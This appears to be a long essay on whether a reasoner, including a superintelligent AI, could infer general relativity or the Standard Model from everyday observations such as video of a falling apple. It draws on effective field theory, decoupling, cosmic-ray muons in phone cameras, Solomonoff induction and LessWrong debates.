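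The weak force causes about 4,000 atoms of potassium-40 to decay in a person's body every second. Roughly a tenth of potassium-40 decays produce argon. Argon makes up about 1 per cent of the air, and almost all of it came from potassium in rocks, so every breath contains a product of the weak force. But argon looks and behaves the same wherever it came from, and nobody noticed it until the 1890s, when Lord Rayleigh found that nitrogen taken from air was half a per cent denser than nitrogen made from chemicals.

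Henri Becquerel came closer to observing the weak force by everyday means. In 1896 he found that a uranium salt darkened photographic plates wrapped in black paper, which showed him that uranium gives off something that passes through paper. Physicists needed nearly four more decades, and measurements of the energies of electrons from radioactive decay, to arrive at Fermi's theory, which still did not determine the W boson's mass.

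Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues showed in 1957 that the weak force treats left and right differently. They cooled cobalt-60 nuclei to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and lined up their spins with a magnetic field. The nuclei emitted more electrons against the direction of their spins than along it, a preference that would be reversed in a mirror.

Everyday life has plenty of left-right differences, but as far as anyone knows the weak force does not cause them. Caraway and spearmint smell different because their main scent molecules are mirror images of each other, and living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. The weak force does give mirror-image molecules slightly different energies. Theorists estimate the difference at roughly 10⁻¹⁷ of the thermal energy at room temperature, and nobody has measured it. Life could have ended up with left-handed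 amino acids by chance, so their dominance is hardly evidence of the weak force.

Neutrino masses are a sign of physics beyond the Standard Model, whose terms give neutrinos no mass. The only dimension-5 terms that its symmetries allow would give them mass (Henning, Lu and colleagues, 2015, *2, 84, 30, 993, 560, 15456, 11962, 261485, ...*). Since 1998, experiments have shown that neutrinos change type as they travel, which requires at least one of them to have a mass of 0.05 eV or more. Dine guesses that the term's coefficient is about the square of the small coupling that gives the tau particle (a still heavier relative of the muon) its mass. A neutrino mass of 0.05 eV then puts the new physics at an energy of about 10²⁰ eV. If the coefficient is about one instead, the energy is nearly 10²⁴ eV. We cannot tell from the mass alone which coefficient is right, and neutrinos could instead get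 their masses from partners that nobody has seen.

Nobody could learn any of this from neutrinos in daily life. Trillions of them pass through a person's body each second, and Carroll estimates that about one interacts there in a lifetime. That seems too low, since the rate at which the Borexino detector in Italy recorded neutrinos from the Sun implies a few thousand in 80 years. Even so, the potassium in a person's body undergoes about that many radioactive decays every second.

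Proton decay is the exception that everyday observation tests best. If protons lived for only 10¹⁶ years on average, about 70,000 would decay in a person's body every second. The physicist Maurice Goldhaber argued that the radiation would kill us, so we know from our survival that protons last longer. I estimate the dose would be about a thousand times the natural background.

The proton's lifetime grows as the fourth power of the energy scale of the dimension-6 terms that cause its decay. Manohar's figure of 10³⁰ years at 10¹⁵ GeV therefore implies that a lifetime of 10¹⁶ years corresponds to about 3 × 10²⁰ eV, some 20 million times the energy of an LHC collision. Anyone who knows that they contain protons can use their own survival to rule out such terms with coefficients near one below that scale. But their survival is consistent with every theory in which protons are stable or nearly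 so, including the Standard Model, so it cannot show which of these theories is correct.

### Precision, and particles that don't decouple

Detecting a heavy particle takes great precision when it adds to a larger effect instead of causing something otherwise forbidden. For example, an electron behaves like a tiny magnet, and loops containing muons, which are 207 times heavier, change the magnet's strength by about 2.8 parts in 10¹². The change is so small because of decoupling, which makes it proportional to the square of the electron-to-muon mass ratio. In 2023 a group at Northwestern University measured the strength to 1.3 parts in 10¹³, which is precise enough to detect the muon's effect.

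A low-energy experiment can therefore detect a much heavier particle. But physicists can recognise the muon's contribution to the electron's magnetic moment only because they can calculate the other contributions about as precisely as the experiment measures the total. That calculation needs the strength of electromagnetism, and the two best measurements of it differ by enough to shift the prediction by about half the muon's contribution.

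Physicists avoid this subtraction when they look for an electric dipole moment of the electron, a slight separation of positive and negative charge along its spin. This would break both mirror symmetry and the symmetry between forward and backward in time. The Standard Model predicts a value that is far too small to detect, so any signal would come from new physics. This experiment and three other searches illustrate how far such measurements are from daily life:

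| What physicists looked for | Result | Equipment | Energy scale it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay of a proton into a positron and a neutral pion | None seen; average lifetime above 2.4 × 10³⁴ years (2020) | Super-Kamiokande, 50,000 tonnes of water under a mountain in Japan | 10²⁵ eV |
| Mass of the neutrino | Below 0.45 eV (2025) | KATRIN, a 200-tonne spectrometer in Germany | 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ eV, with the 0.05 eV minimum |
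| Electric dipole moment of the electron | Below 4.1 × 10⁻³⁰ electron charges times centimetres (2023) | Trapped molecular ions in Colorado | 10¹³ eV |
| Extra invisible particles from Z decays | None; 2.9963 ± 0.0074 neutrino types | A collider ring 27 kilometres round | 4 × 10¹⁰ eV |

The decoupling theorem doesn't apply to particles that are heavy because they couple strongly to the Higgs field, and physicists used this to estimate the top quark's mass before they found it. Loops of top quarks change the relative strength of two kinds of weak process, one that transfers electric charge and one that doesn't. The change grows as the square of the top quark's mass and is about 0.9 per cent at the measured mass. By early 1994, physicists had used precise measurements of the Z boson to estimate the mass at about 175 GeV, give or take about 20 GeV. Two teams at Fermilab announced the discovery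 in 1995, and the mass is now known to be about 173 GeV.

The estimate assumed that the rest of the Standard Model was correct, and it used data from collisions at about 91 GeV. The 0.9 per cent change also exists at everyday energies, but only in weak processes, so it has no visible effect on an apple.

Higgs boson production is an even clearer exception. In proton collisions the boson forms mostly when two gluons, the carriers of the strong force, fuse through a loop of heavy quarks. A heavier quark is harder to produce in the loop, but its coupling to the Higgs field is stronger by the same factor, so its mass cancels out of the result. Two more heavy quarks like the top would triple the amplitude and make Higgs bosons form about nine times as often. The LHC produces them at the rate the Standard Model predicts, to within about 10 per cent, so physicists could rule out a fourth family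 of quarks in its simplest form, however heavy.

### Muons in a phone camera

High-energy particles also reach everyday places from space. Cosmic rays, which are mostly protons, hit the upper atmosphere and produce showers of other particles, including muons. About one muon per square centimetre reaches sea level every minute, according to *Muon Bulb* (Elangovan, 2026), which describes a household LED bulb that contains a detector and flashes when a muon passes through. A typical muon at sea level has an energy of about 4 × 10⁹ eV.

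The energies of these muons contradict the first premise of the tennis-ball argument, that everyday observation involves only low energies. They also contradict Carroll's statement that all the radiation we absorb lies below 10⁹ eV, but not his conclusion, because they are still well within the tested range.

Muons are invisible to the eye, but camera sensors can register them. *Data Acquisition System for a Distributed Smartphone Cosmic Ray Observatory* (2021) explains that radiation appears as bright isolated pixels or small clusters on a dark background. Two projects have tried to use this effect. DECO, an Android app released in 2014, had users in 60 countries by 2017, according to *The particle detector in your pocket* (2017). Whiteson, Mulhearn and colleagues described the other project, CRAYFIS, in *Observing Ultra-High Energy Cosmic Rays with Smartphones* (2014), which proposed using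 the world's phones as one large detector for cosmic rays above 10¹⁸ eV.

Other physicists doubted the plan. *(In)Feasability of Studying Ultra-High-Energy Cosmic Rays with Smartphones* (2015) concluded that it was unlikely to work unless the app became much more popular than existing science apps. *Cosmic-Ray Extremely Distributed Observatory* (2018) estimated that matching the largest observatories would take about a million phones.

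The rarest cosmic rays are much more energetic than any particle in an accelerator. The record is about 3 × 10²⁰ eV, and when such a particle hits a proton in the air, the available energy is about 50 times that of an LHC collision. Carroll's 2021 paper counts the most energetic cosmic rays as astrophysics, outside everyday life.

Tracks in a phone's camera sensor can help identify the particles that made them. A muon usually leaves a straight track, while the less energetic electrons from radioactive decay scatter and leave crooked ones. The DECO team used this difference to sort tracks, and used the lengths of muon tracks to measure the thickness of a phone sensor's sensitive layer (*Measurement of camera image sensor depletion thickness with cosmic rays*, 2015). Using phones, tablets and small computers, Takano, Udo and colleagues found that particle counts varied with altitude and latitude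 (*Development of a cosmic ray detector using CMOS sensors embedded in smartphones*, 2026). The latitude effect arises because the Earth's magnetic field deflects charged particles. One could infer from such data that charged particles arrive from space.

The tracks do not identify the particles as muons. Borisyak, Usvyatsov and colleagues (2017) note in *Muon Trigger for Mobile Phones* that muon tracks are sometimes hard to distinguish from sensor noise. For *Measurement of Smartphone Sensor Efficiency to Cosmic Ray Muons* (2021), physicists had to place separate detectors next to the phones to know when a muon had passed through. Physicists recognised the muon as a new particle in the 1930s by photographing tracks in cloud chambers, where a magnetic field bent the particles' paths and metal plates slowed them.

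The phone apps count as purpose-built experiments, although the instrument is cheap, because they need the lens covered to make the background black and software to pick out the rare frames that contain a track. Ordinary webcam video contains the same hits, mixed in with the picture. A webcam sensor with an area of a tenth of a square centimetre receives at most one muon every ten minutes or so, or about 50,000 a year. The chance that one arrives during three frames of a falling apple is about 1 in 6,000, and video compression would probably erase most of its track.

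### Unknown terms and rival theories

To allow for whatever lies above the cutoff, physicists extend the Standard Model with every irrelevant term that its symmetries permit. Henning and colleagues counted the independent ones, first for a single family of particles (one pair of quarks, the electron and its neutrino) and then for the three known families:

| Dimension of the term | One family | Three families |
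|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 12 |
| 6 | 84 | 3,045 |
| 7 | 30 | 1,542 |
| 8 | 993 | 44,807 |

The Standard Model has 19 constants if neutrinos have no mass. Adding terms up to dimension 8 introduces another 49,406 constants that experimenters would have to measure. For a process at 10 eV and a cutoff of 10¹¹ eV, by power counting, the dimension-6 terms are suppressed by 10⁻²⁰ and the dimension-8 terms by 10⁻⁴⁰. Everyday observation therefore provides almost no information about these added terms, except for the ones that would destroy protons.

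Even exact values for the coefficients would leave the deeper theory open. Zhang (2021), in *SMEFTs living on the edge*, gives an example with two possible heavy particles that interact with electrons. One has spin, with mass M₁ and coupling g₁, and the other has none, with mass M₂ and coupling g₂. Both contribute to the same dimension-6 term:

coefficient = −g₁²/2M₁² + g₂²/2M₂²

A coefficient of exactly zero could mean that neither particle exists, or that both exist and their effects cancel. Any other value also has infinitely many solutions.

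Physicists call working back from coefficients to a high-energy theory the inverse problem, and working back from Fermi's constant was a simple case. *The automation of SMEFT-Assisted Constraints on UV-Complete Models* (2023) describes a way to find which combinations of high-energy constants the data can determine in a given theory. In its example theory, which has one extra heavy particle, the same coefficients lead to two different solutions for the couplings.

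Zhang finds that the dimension-8 terms are more informative. Basic principles of quantum field theory require certain combinations of their coefficients to be positive or zero, so the two heavy particles' contributions have the same sign and cannot cancel. If the matching dimension-8 coefficient were exactly zero, neither particle could exist. For some other values, the coefficients would determine which kinds of heavy particle exist, but not their masses. In general, infinitely many theories still fit any finite list of coefficients, because a theory can contain any number of heavy particles. Zhang cites studies suggesting that an upgraded LHC or a future collider could measure some dimension-8 terms reasonably well.

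## Can simplicity and consistency supply what the data leave out?

Everyday things would look the same if the heavy quarks were different, and a video of a falling apple would look the same under Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's. A reasoner still doesn't have to treat all the theories that fit the data as equally probable. If two theories make the data equally probable, the likelihood ratio is one and Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged, so a theory that starts out a tenth as probable as its rival is still a tenth as probable after a trillion frames of video.

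The appeal to simplicity and consistency is the best reply to the tennis-ball argument. Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration, and a theory with a high enough prior can be considered without support from the data. But the data would not confirm the theory either, so the reply is only as good as the reasons for the prior. The usual reason is simplicity. Another is consistency, because surprisingly few theories obey both quantum mechanics and special relativity.

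### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff published a way to turn simplicity into a number in 1964. His method treats everything a reasoner has observed as one long string of bits, which suits a webcam. In outline:

1. Choose a general-purpose computer and a language for its programs.
2. Feed it programs whose bits come from tossing a coin. A particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves a program's prior.
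3. Discard every program whose output contradicts the observations so far.
4. Predict the next bit from the remaining programs, weighting each by its prior.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives a guarantee for this method. If each prediction is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened, the mixture's total score never falls behind that of any single hypothesis in it by more than a fixed amount, no matter how much data there is. For a hypothesis with a 10,000-bit program, that amount is about 10,000 bits.

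No computer can carry out the method. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the basic argument in 1963. For any program that predicts sequences, we can construct a sequence that always continues with a bit to which the program gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, but the program never learns to predict it, so no program can learn to predict every computable sequence.

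Sterkenburg also doubts that the method justifies a preference for simplicity. The guarantee requires only that every hypothesis gets some weight, and one can arrive at the same family of priors without mentioning program length. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) does justify the preference, by assuming that every computable universe exists and that we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program up to some large length L. If the shortest program that fits our observations has length l, about 2^(L−l) longer programs consist of that program followed by filler that the computer never reads. Short programs therefore account for most of the universes we could be in. The proof works, but it replaces a preference for simple theories with an assumption about how universes come to exist that seems no easier to check.

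### Newton against Einstein

Suppose the shortest program for Einstein's theory of gravity is longer than the shortest one for Newton's. The table gives the resulting odds. The last column shows how far a single measurement that agrees with Einstein's prediction would have to be from Newton's to make the odds even again.

| Extra length of Einstein's program | Prior odds against Einstein | Miss needed, in multiples of the typical error |
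|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 to 1 | 1.2 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 | 3.7 |
| 100 bits | 10³⁰ to 1 | 12 |
| 1,000 bits | 10³⁰¹ to 1 | 37 |

General relativity is plausibly "under direct consideration" if its handicap against Newtonian gravity is ten bits, but only nominally if the handicap is a thousand, unless the reasoner has a telescope. Mercury's orbit precesses 43 arcseconds per century more than Newtonian gravity predicts. If astronomers know that figure to within 1 arcsecond, it provides about 1,300 bits of evidence for general relativity, enough to overcome the larger handicap.

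Even then, counting bits does not necessarily favor general relativity. Asaph Hall's version of Newton's law, which changes the exponent to 2.00000016, fits Mercury's orbit just as well. Specifying that exponent precisely enough takes about 28 bits, so on Mercury's orbit alone, counting bits favors Hall's law if the program for general relativity is more than 28 bits longer than the one for Newton's law. Ernest Brown's work on the Moon's orbit ruled out Hall's law in 1903.

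Nobody seems to have worked out the lengths of these programs. Hutter estimates the length for the Standard Model and gravity together. The equations and constants fill about a page, the meanings of the symbols another, and the underlying mathematics a third. A program that simulates the universe would take perhaps ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and the shortest one might be a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. He calls these figures a rule-of-thumb guess, and notes that the axioms are probably inconsistent as they stand. Three webcam frames contain 22 million bits before compression, far more than this estimate for the laws of physics. But the choice between Newton and Einstein depends on the difference in length between their programs, which his estimate doesn't give.

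### The dispute under titotal's post

In the LessWrong comments on titotal's post, people argued over whether Einstein's theory is more complicated than Newton's at all. One commenter said that titotal had treated Newton's theory as the default without a reason. Both theories predict the inverse-square law when gravity is weak, so observing that law favours neither. And Einstein's field equations fit on one line:

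R_μν − ½Rg_μν + Λg_μν = κT_μν

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, with Λ here standing for the cosmological constant, and the right side describes matter and energy. The commenter suspected that people who find this complicated count the mathematics of curved spaces toward the complexity of Einstein's theory but don't count flat space toward the complexity of Newton's. A mind that had spent many lifetimes on geometry wouldn't see it that way.

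titotal answered that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols, and that Einstein's equations get ugly once someone writes out what the symbols stand for. Newton's theory would also take fewer lines of code in a simulation of a falling apple, though titotal would use neither theory there and just write F = mg. The commenter thought this mixed up simplicity with ease of simulation. Programmers round off positions because computers have limited memory, and they don't conclude that space comes in steps of that size. Physicists consider the theory of quarks and gluons elegant, although in many situations nobody knows how to simulate it.

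The commenter is mostly right by Solomonoff's standard, because that standard ignores how long a program takes to run. It counts the instructions for solving an equation as well as the equation itself, but with unlimited computing power those instructions can be crude and short. The F = mg program is a problem for both sides because it is shorter than either theory and would take billions of frames to reject.

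titotal's better answer is about what there is to explain. titotal accepted that general relativity was arguably the simplest theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew, because it fitted gravity together with Maxwell's equations and the evidence about the speed of light. Three pictures of an apple contain nothing to fit together. The commenter agreed that general relativity is much more natural for someone who already has strong evidence for special relativity, and declined to defend the three-frame claim.

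### Which language?

The disagreement about geometry comes from the first step of Solomonoff's method, the choice of a programming language. In a language with curved geometry built in, Einstein's theory is short and Newton's may be longer, since Newton–Cartan theory has to describe time and space separately. In a language built around flat space and forces, Newton's theory is shorter. Adding a translator turns a program in one language into a program in the other, so a theory's lengths in the two languages differ by at most the length of the translator. But a translator that has to define curved geometry could easily take hundreds of bits, and a difference of even a hundred bits changes a theory's prior probability by a factor of about 10³⁰.

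*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that one can get any prediction from a short sequence by choosing a suitable language, but that the predictions stop depending on the language as the data grow. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) accepts that the ideal versions of Solomonoff prediction converge but argues that computable approximations to them don't reliably do so.

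Even perfect convergence wouldn't help here, because only the predictions converge. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same next frame of the apple, so two reasoners with different languages can agree about every future frame and disagree forever about how likely each theory is. The treatise also suggests starting the data with everything scientists already know. That would largely remove the dependence on language, but it would give the reasoner the results of the experiments that the webcam was supposed to replace.

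### Bridge rules

To predict any pixels, the reasoner needs both a theory of physics and bridge rules, which specify how the laws of a world produce the reasoner's own data. Another commenter argued that bridge rules make up most of the length of any physical hypothesis about the apple. Besides the law of gravity, the reasoner has to infer that there is a camera taking a picture on an Earth-sized planet where apples grow.

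Hutter treats a camera as the observer and includes its program in the length of the theory. By his count, specifying the observer's location takes only 111 bits: 75 to pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 for the planet, and 33 for one person among seven billion. This total leaves out perception, because the program must also turn the state of the universe at that location into a list of brightness values through a lens, a sensor and a file format.

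Someone replying to the commenter guessed that the bridge rules might fit into a megabyte, and that a gigabyte of video could be enough to infer the laws. A gigabyte is about 36 seconds of uncompressed webcam video. A megabyte is 8 million bits, while a compressed picture of 640 by 480 pixels takes perhaps 400,000 bits, and three nearly identical frames take little more. If the bridge rules take up anything like a megabyte, describing the three pictures directly would require far fewer bits than deriving them from the laws of the universe.

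The first commenter guessed that an ideal reasoner would therefore prefer hypotheses with more complicated laws than Newton's and simpler bridge rules. Yudkowsky's story includes such a hypothesis, that the grids encode a cellular automaton. Its laws act directly on the cells, so it doesn't need to describe a camera.

Bridge rules mainly lower the odds of physics as a whole relative to programs that merely draw pictures. They affect the odds between Newton and Einstein much less, because both theories need the same code for the camera, planet and apple, and its length cancels. A longer and more varied video reduces the disadvantage of physics, because a drawing program needs more code for each new object, while a physics program needs to specify the laws and the camera only once.

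### Apples without physics

One objection, made by a LessWrong commenter, is that apples are themselves evidence of deep laws, because a world with only Newton's mechanics would have no stable atoms and no chemistry. The commenter suggested that a reasoner could work out which simple, coherent laws lead to life and would end up favouring quantum mechanics and general relativity.

titotal had tried to block this move with the computer-generated apple and grass. A simulated apple can have any properties its programmer likes, and the AI cannot tell whether it is in a simulation. titotal adds that simulation makes Ockham's razor sharper, since it would be a waste of effort to build general relativity into a simulation the size of a falling apple.

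Another commenter replied that such simulations are more complicated than physics. This is plausible for a full graphics package with a detailed model of an apple, but a crude drawing program can be short. If the picture comes from a person with a computer, that person's world has its own laws, and the apple is indirect evidence about them. Given the simulation objection, the reasoner can conclude only that if the camera shows a physical apple, the apple has chemistry. The commenter who proposed the argument from life conceded this.

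On the evidence of apples alone, a simplicity prior gives little reason to prefer quarks to a theory that takes nuclei as elementary and lists them. Chemistry needs only the charges and masses of nuclei. An apple consists mainly of about a dozen elements, and giving each nucleus a charge and a rough mass takes about 11 bits, or some 130 bits in all. The quark theory would have to be shorter than that to be preferred, and it needs a symmetry, several fields and at least three constants. Quarks could well be the shorter explanation for all 254 or so stable nuclei, since listing those takes about 2,800 bits at the same rate, but chemists and physicists learned that list in laboratories.

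### What quantum mechanics and relativity require together

Consistency narrows the choice much further than simplicity does. The main result is the folk theorem on which Carroll bases his account of everyday physics. Weinberg, in *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*, a talk from 1996, sketches the reasoning:

1. Special relativity and quantum mechanics together classify the possible particles by mass and spin, a built-in quantity of rotation.
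2. One can write any quantum theory of particles using operations that create or destroy a particle.
3. Distant experiments must give unrelated results. The natural way to ensure this is to build the energy from products of these operations that act close together.
4. Observers who move differently can disagree about the order of two events if light could not travel from one to the other. The theory must give the same results in either order.
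5. To satisfy this, each operation that destroys a particle has to appear together with one that creates its antiparticle. The combination is a quantum field.

Antimatter therefore follows from principles. Paul Dirac used a forerunner of this reasoning to predict the electron's antiparticle in 1931, and Carl Anderson found it in cosmic rays the next year.

Weinberg himself acknowledges that he did not know how to state the theorem precisely, that the argument assumes interactions weak enough for a step-by-step expansion, and that it has little bearing on strongly curved spacetime. String theory, which replaces point particles with tiny strings, is a counterexample to the claim that only field theories can satisfy the principles. It fits the weaker claim that any theory satisfying them looks like a field theory at low energies, and Weinberg knew of no counterexample to that.

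### Gravity from a massless particle

The same principles nearly determine general relativity. In quantum field theory, particles carry forces, and a force with unlimited range requires a massless particle. Weinberg states that relativity requires a massless particle of spin 1, such as the photon, to obey gauge invariance, and one of spin 2 to obey the equivalence principle.

He had derived this in 1964 by considering a collision that also emits a massless particle of very low energy. For different observers to agree on the probability, a certain sum over all the colliding particles, outgoing minus incoming, has to be zero:

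- For spin 1, the sum of the couplings eₙ must be zero. This is the conservation of electric charge.
- For spin 2, the sum of gₙpₙ must be zero, where gₙ is a particle's coupling to gravity and pₙ is its energy and momentum.

Energy and momentum are already conserved, so the spin-2 condition holds if every coupling gₙ is the same. If the couplings differed, the condition would be an extra conservation law forbidding almost every collision in which particles change direction. Gravity must therefore couple to everything with the same strength, which is why stones and apples fall alike. For spin 3 and above, the corresponding condition can hold only if the couplings are zero, so such particles cannot carry long-range forces.

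In 1970 Stanley Deser derived Einstein's equations from a massless spin-2 field in flat spacetime, with matter's energy and momentum as its source. Matter exchanges energy with the field, so matter's energy alone isn't conserved, and the equations are consistent only if the source includes the field's own energy. Adding that energy changes the field's energy, which requires a further correction, and so on without end. Deser found a way to add up the whole series in one step.

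This supports Yudkowsky's claim much better than the brevity of the equations does. A reasoner who already accepts quantum mechanics and special relativity can reject Newton's theory, because in it gravity acts instantly, and then consider the possible spins of the particle that carries gravity. A spin-1 force makes like charges repel, while spin 0 and spin 2 make masses attract. Spin 0 gives a theory like Nordström's, in which gravity does not bend light. With only a few main candidates left, general relativity starts with a considerable share of the probability.

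The reasoner still can't choose between spin 0 and spin 2 from everyday observations, and mixtures of the two are also consistent. The argument depends on two starting principles, and a falling apple supports neither. Flames, magnets and batteries support them far better, for an observer who can interpret what they see.

### What consistency leaves open

Many different theories are consistent. The symmetry behind the Standard Model's forces is one of infinitely many that would work. Consistency does link some properties of particles. The electric charges in each family of particles must add up to zero when each quark is counted three times, once for each kind of strong charge: 3 × (2/3 − 1/3) + 0 − 1 = 0. But since each family balances by itself, this doesn't explain why there are three families. When physicists identified the muon as a heavier copy of the electron, I. I. Rabi reportedly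 asked, "Who ordered that?" Consistency also leaves the masses and the strengths of the forces free within wide limits.

Hutter guesses that string theory takes about as long to describe as the Standard Model with gravity, though it was meant to be simpler. He says it is essentially free of adjustable constants, but it has many solutions, and a full description must specify which one is our world. Choosing among 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions, a commonly quoted estimate, would take about 1,660 bits.

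A unified theory of the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces could in principle let us infer the top quark's mass from the proton's, by fixing the strong coupling at high energy. Weinberg recalls that he, Howard Georgi and Helen Quinn found that the strengths of the three forces converge at about 10¹⁵ GeV. The simplest such theory, which Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed in 1974, implied that protons decay within roughly 10³⁰ years. Experiments in the 1980s showed that protons last longer, so the simplest theory was wrong.

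A correct one would also need to be very precise. The inverse of the strong coupling is about 41 at 10¹⁵ GeV, and the formula that relates the two masses implies that a 1 per cent error in that number changes the inferred mass of the top quark by a factor of about 50.

Decoupling thus makes the low-energy form of a theory easier to guess and the high-energy theory harder. It also weakens the case for trusting simplicity. Dirac could have added a term to his equation that changed the electron's magnetic strength, and Weinberg imagines him leaving it out as ugly and unnecessary. Weinberg thinks this was a good strategy, but for a bad reason. In an effective theory, the complicated terms seem to be missing only because their effects fade at low energies. He likewise sees no reason to take Einstein's equations as final, since further terms with more powers of the curvature would not show up in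 astronomy.

The simplicity of everyday physical laws is weak evidence that the deepest laws are simple, because complicated high-energy theories also look simple at everyday scales.

### Naturalness

Physicists have tried to work around decoupling by asking why the measured constants have the values they do. The coefficients of relevant terms have units of energy to a positive power, and power counting suggests that they should be about as large as the cutoff allows. If a coefficient is far smaller, then either large contributions cancel by coincidence or new particles appear at a lower energy and suppress them. Physicists call a theory natural if it needs no such coincidence.

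This kind of reasoning has succeeded at least once. Two types of neutral kaon, particles made of quarks, differ in mass by only about 3.5 millionths of an electronvolt. If only the three kinds of quark known in the early 1970s existed, the weak force should have made the difference much larger. In 1974, Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used the small difference to estimate that a fourth quark, the charm quark, had a mass of about 1.5 GeV. Experimenters found the charm quark that November, and its mass is now estimated at about 1.3 GeV.

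The Higgs boson was the next test. Its mass squared is the coefficient of a relevant term. Weinberg says that nobody knows why its mass is 125 GeV rather than something near 10¹⁵ GeV. If 10¹⁵ GeV is the right scale for new physics, contributions to the mass squared have to cancel to about one part in 10²⁶.

On Quantum Frontiers, Preskill traces this argument to Wilson, and to a 1979 paper by Leonard Susskind that credits Wilson. Susskind proposed replacing the Higgs boson with a new strong force. Others favoured supersymmetry, in which every known particle has a heavier partner that cancels most of its contribution to the Higgs boson's mass. The largest contribution comes from the top quark. By a standard estimate, it reaches the size of the mass itself at a cutoff of about 450 GeV, so physicists expected new particles near that energy, or at a few thousand GeV if they accepted a cancellation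 of one part in a hundred.

The Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012 and has since found dozens of new combinations of quarks, but so far no elementary particle outside the Standard Model. In the simplest supersymmetric models, its searches rule out gluon partners up to about 2,000 GeV and top-quark partners up to about 1,200 GeV. In a 2013 post, Preskill asked whether Wilson had steered physicists wrong. A comment under the post quotes a paper in which Wilson later called his own argument a "blunder". The energy of empty space, also a relevant term, is even further from its natural size.

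The results show how much the inference depended on the prior, though they don't prove that naturalness is false, since the partners could be slightly too heavy for the collider. A reasoner who counts bits might never have made that inference, because a cancellation of one part in 10²⁶ takes only about 86 bits to write down. That is close to the 78 bits that Hutter allows for finding the Earth, and a new symmetry that removed the coincidence could take more.

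### Positivity bounds

Positivity bounds are safer than naturalness because they rely on principles that any acceptable high-energy theory should obey. One example is Zhang's dimension-8 terms, whose contributions cannot cancel. Allan Adams, Nima Arkani-Hamed and three colleagues explained the general idea in 2006.

Take two light particles that collide at low energy and continue in their original directions. Part of the amplitude grows as as², where s is the square of the collision energy and a is a coefficient that experimenters can measure at low energy. If no signal travels faster than light and the amplitude doesn't grow too fast at high energies, then for nearly massless particles

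a = (2/π) ∫ σ(s)/s² ds

Here σ(s) measures how likely the particles are to interact at each energy, including energies far above the cutoff. A probability can't be negative, so a can't be either. Every heavy particle that the collision could produce adds to a, and these contributions can't cancel, so a small measured value limits how strongly each of them can interact.

Photons, for example, can scatter off one another through electron loops. Both of the coefficients involved are positive, so light travels very slightly slower than c through a strong magnetic field. A negative coefficient would make light go faster than c in such a field, and finding one would mean that every high-energy theory that respects the principles is wrong, whatever its particles. Gravity complicates the bounds because its long range makes the amplitude infinite in exactly the forward direction, so small negative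 values may be acceptable.

A positivity bound on a single coefficient rules out negative values. This restricts theories at energies nobody can reach, but experimenters still need to measure the coefficient to find its size. For light scattering off light at the energies of a torch beam, the effect is of order 10⁻²², so everyday observation can't reveal the sign, and measuring it takes a laboratory.

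## What follows for superintelligent AI

Three frames of a falling apple could not establish general relativity, but Yudkowsky's broader point in *That Alien Message* is that the most anyone could learn from a set of data is far more than people actually learn from it. Even the story's civilisation of Einsteins, which spends ten years on each picture, falls far short of that limit. He would like to add that nobody, not even a Bayesian superintelligence, will ever come close to it, but he doesn't trust himself to say what such a mind could never do. He would still bet money on it at moderate odds.

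The LessWrong commenter who defended the simplicity of Einstein's equations against titotal also cared only about the broader point, and wrote that it didn't matter to them whether the three-frame claim was an overstatement. The commenter thought that Yudkowsky sometimes makes statements much stronger than his larger point needs, and that these turn out to be false on close examination.

In 2009, LessWrong readers discussed a computer program that had recovered laws of mechanics from recordings of swinging pendulums. One reader objected that its makers had told it to look for conserved quantities in a situation where they knew this would work. Yudkowsky agreed that the result did not support his claim about a Bayesian superintelligence, and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

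A better reasoner could have done much more with some of the facts people already had. Chemists handled gold and lead for centuries without suspecting relativity, and physicists had the right theory of matter for four decades before anyone could show why stones are stable. But an apple's fall contains practically no information about the mass of the top quark, so on that question people already do about as well as any reasoner could.

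### Looking the laws up

In a follow-up post, titotal points out that any AI with internet access can easily learn general relativity by reading about it on Wikipedia. The webcam case matters only for an AI cut off from human records, such as one whose makers confine it and show it only video. Language models learn textbook physics from the enormous amounts of text they are trained on.

Text is also a far richer source of evidence than video, because it describes experiments designed to make small effects visible. If an AI reads about the extra precession of Mercury's orbit and thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the report is false, the report provides at most about 20 bits of evidence against Newtonian gravity. Getting as much evidence from falling apples would take around 10²⁷ webcam frames.

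Current models also reason well with the physics they have read. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong and found only 12 genuine physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* The rest came from faulty questions, reference answers or grading. The audit covered only written problems with checkable answers, where someone had already decided what to ask.

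### An AI with the physics of 1911

In 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a different test, in which an AI is given only what physicists knew in about 1911 and passes if it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

This test is much easier than the webcam case, because by 1911 physicists had most of the evidence. They had special relativity and Hermann Minkowski's description of it as a geometry of spacetime. Loránd Eötvös had shown that different materials fall at the same rate to within about one part in 20 million. Astronomers knew of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit and had already rejected Hall's modified version of Newton's law. An AI that passed would show that a reasoner can infer the theory from the results of good experiments, but not that it could do so from watching apples fall.

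In *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Zahavy (2026) doubts that current models could pass. He argues that language models are good at finding patterns and are getting good at formal proof, but lack a way to generate new explanations. He uses general relativity as his example because Einstein had little observational data. According to The Decoder, Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions.

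Einstein's example partly supports Yudkowsky. If Einstein needed little data, other physicists were limited by their thinking, and a better thinker might have reached his theory sooner. But Einstein's assumptions, such as the constant speed of light, rested on decades of laboratory work on electricity, magnetism and light.

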